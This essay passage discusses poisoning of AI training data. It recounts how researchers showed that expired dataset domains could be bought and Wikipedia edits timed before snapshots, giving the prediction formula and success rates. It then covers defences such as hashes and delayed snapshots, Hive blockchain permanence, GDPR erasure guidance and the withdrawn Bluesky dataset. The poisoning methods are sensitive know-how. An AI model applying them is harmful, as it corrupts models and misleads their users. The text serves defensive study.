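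Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, all from domains that together would have cost $1,000. They then trained a model on this copy and succeeded 60% of the time in making it misidentify a chosen picture. The poisoned images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, a tiny share, as in the experiment that planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

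The researchers also bought some expired domains connected with ten datasets. They returned an error to anyone who requested an image, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

The fix is to publish each image's address with a hash of the image, the same kind of short code that developers use to find identical pages. The developer calculates the hash of the downloaded image and discards the image if its hash doesn't match the published one. Six datasets now include hashes, and the researchers updated the most popular download tool with an option to check them.

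This protection can also discard harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, although many had probably only been resized or re-encoded.

A list of Hive posts would always point to the same text, because the text in an old block never changes and its hash will always match. But the pages that a post links to can change. Suppose someone honestly recommended a wallet's website in 2018 and the wallet's makers later let the domain expire. If a scammer buys the domain, the old post will link to a scam. The author can edit the post, but the original recommendation stays on the chain with a trustworthy date and signature.

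### Edits timed before a snapshot

The other weakness that Carlini and colleagues found affects datasets built from regular snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But Wikipedia asks developers to use its official snapshots, and at the time of the study it made these on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could predict when it would reach a given article:

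predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time it copied the article last time − start of last snapshot)

If Wikipedia copied an article nine hours into the previous snapshot, it would copy it about nine hours into the next one. Most predictions of the copying time were right to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before the predicted time, and the snapshot would keep it even if a volunteer undid it soon afterwards.

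The researchers made no edits themselves. They estimated from records of past edits that attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing would reduce that number, but the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and more attempts could raise it. Many smaller Wikipedias were easier targets, and the estimate reached 25.3% for one of them.

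Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since volunteers took about two and a half hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also wait before releasing a snapshot and apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method would catch a subtle falsehood that editors never notice.

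On Hive the thief doesn't need to time a post carefully, because nobody can revert it and it will be there whenever a developer copies the chain. Waiting could still help the developer, because other users' downvotes and warnings build up after a post appears, and these are permanent too. A developer could collect only posts at least a month old and leave out those that readers had flagged. This filter would be only as reliable as the flags, and a thief who owned or rented enough stake could cancel some of the downvotes.

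For the web in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. Duplicate front ends and multiple accounts make this rule harder to apply to paid platforms.

### Signatures, dates and exact copies

Permanence also has advantages for someone building a corpus. Authors sign their posts on Hive, so a developer can check that nobody has altered the text and can find everything else the same account has published. On an ordinary website, readers have to trust the owner on both points.

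The dates of blocks may be even more valuable. Each block includes a code calculated from the previous block, so inserting a post into an old block would break every later link in the chain, and people who hold copies would notice. A post in a block from October 2022 must therefore have existed then, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A block's date is better evidence than the date on a web page or a Farcaster post, which the author can choose.

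The same idea works for text stored elsewhere. Matzutt and colleagues describe digital notary services that put a document's hash in a Bitcoin transaction. Anyone with the document can later recalculate the hash and confirm that it existed by the date of the transaction, but the document's contents cannot be read from the chain.

A post dated before ChatGPT's release wasn't necessarily written by a person. Bots were already filling Steemit with templates and copied news in 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Common Crawl's old archives also provide reliable dates, and they cover far more text than the blockchain does. A block's date is therefore most useful for posts that no crawler saved at the time.

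Permanent text also allows an exact audit. If a developer published the range of blocks it used and the program that cleaned them, outsiders could rebuild the same corpus. If investigators discovered the thief's posts two years later, they could find out which models had trained on them. With ordinary web pages, this works only if the developer keeps and shares a copy, because the originals may have changed. But developers would have to publish their selection, and few companies have disclosed even how many posts they use from each site.

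But a signature doesn't identify the person behind the account or show that a statement is true. The thief's forty accounts would pass every signature check. Signatures become useful when a developer has another reason to trust an account, for example because a wallet company's website lists it as the company's official Hive account.

### Erasure under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask organisations to erase their personal data in many circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that very little changed between the two versions.

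The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reject the argument that an organisation may ignore the law because its technology makes deletion impossible. If a blockchain's designers did not provide for deletion, complying "may require deleting the whole blockchain". The guidelines also strongly discourage storing personal data as plain text, which is how Hive stores its posts. Even a pseudonymous account's key can count as personal data if people could reasonably use it to identify the owner.

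The EDPB prefers designs that store the data outside the blockchain and put only a proof of its existence on the chain. One option is a hash made with a secret key. An ordinary hash of a phone number gives little protection, because a computer can calculate the hashes of all possible phone numbers and look for a match. Someone without the secret key can't do this, and once the organisation deletes both the key and the original data, nobody should be able to connect the hash to a person. Encrypting the data on the chain and later destroying the key is less safe, since someone may eventually break the encryption.

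A social network could use this design for posts, keeping the text on a server and a keyed hash of it on the chain. Authors could prove when they wrote something and could still delete it. But readers would depend on the server's owner to keep the text available, and people put posts on a blockchain largely to avoid that dependence.

The guidelines allow an organisation to put identifiable data on a public chain if its purpose requires the information to stay public for as long as the chain exists, and if it has assessed and reduced the risks. An official register might qualify, but a holiday diary posted for tokens probably would not.

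It is also unclear who would have to answer a request for erasure on Hive. According to the EDPB, people who run a blockchain's computers may be legally responsible if they have a decisive influence over what data it handles and why. The EDPB encourages them to form a company or consortium to take on this responsibility. Hive's elected witnesses, who decide which software upgrades to adopt, seem likely to qualify. The rules can apply wherever a blockchain's computers are, according to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*. However, they would be hard to enforce against pseudonymous witnesses, who may live anywhere. A company that runs a front end is easier to find, but it can only hide the post.

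Several academics and companies objected to the draft. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani complained that it overlooked immutability and was disconnected from the way blockchains operate. Others claimed that it amounted to a ban on public blockchains. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) classed that claim as a general opinion unrelated to the substance of the guidelines. The academics are right that nobody can realistically delete a chain with copies around the world. The EDPB answers that organisations should think about this before choosing a blockchain. That advice is sensible for new projects, but it came years too late for the posts already on Steem and Hive.

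Developers who copy posts to train models have their own duties under the GDPR. At the same meeting in July 2026, the EDPB announced separate guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

### A withdrawn Bluesky dataset

Even without a blockchain, copies of a post can remain after its author withdraws consent. In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million posts from Bluesky, a social network whose users can delete what they write. He had collected them from a public stream of new posts. Many users were angry that nobody had asked them. Van Strien soon took the dataset down and apologised, acknowledging that he had not respected principles of transparency and consent.

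Within days, other people had uploaded larger collections, at least one of them in response to the complaints. Taking down the original stopped new downloads from that page, but it didn't remove existing copies or prevent anyone from collecting the same posts again. Bluesky said it didn't train generative AI on users' posts, but it couldn't make outsiders follow that policy. In 2025 it proposed a setting that would let users say whether they allowed AI training. Like robots.txt, the setting would work only if the people collecting the data respected it.

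Developers who want to respect authors' changes of mind can check their collection against the network before each training run and drop any posts that have disappeared. Deletions are public on Bluesky and Farcaster, so a program can do this automatically. On Hive, developers can use only the latest version of each post and leave out posts that their authors have deleted from view. The old text would still be in the blocks, but developers could keep it out of the next model.
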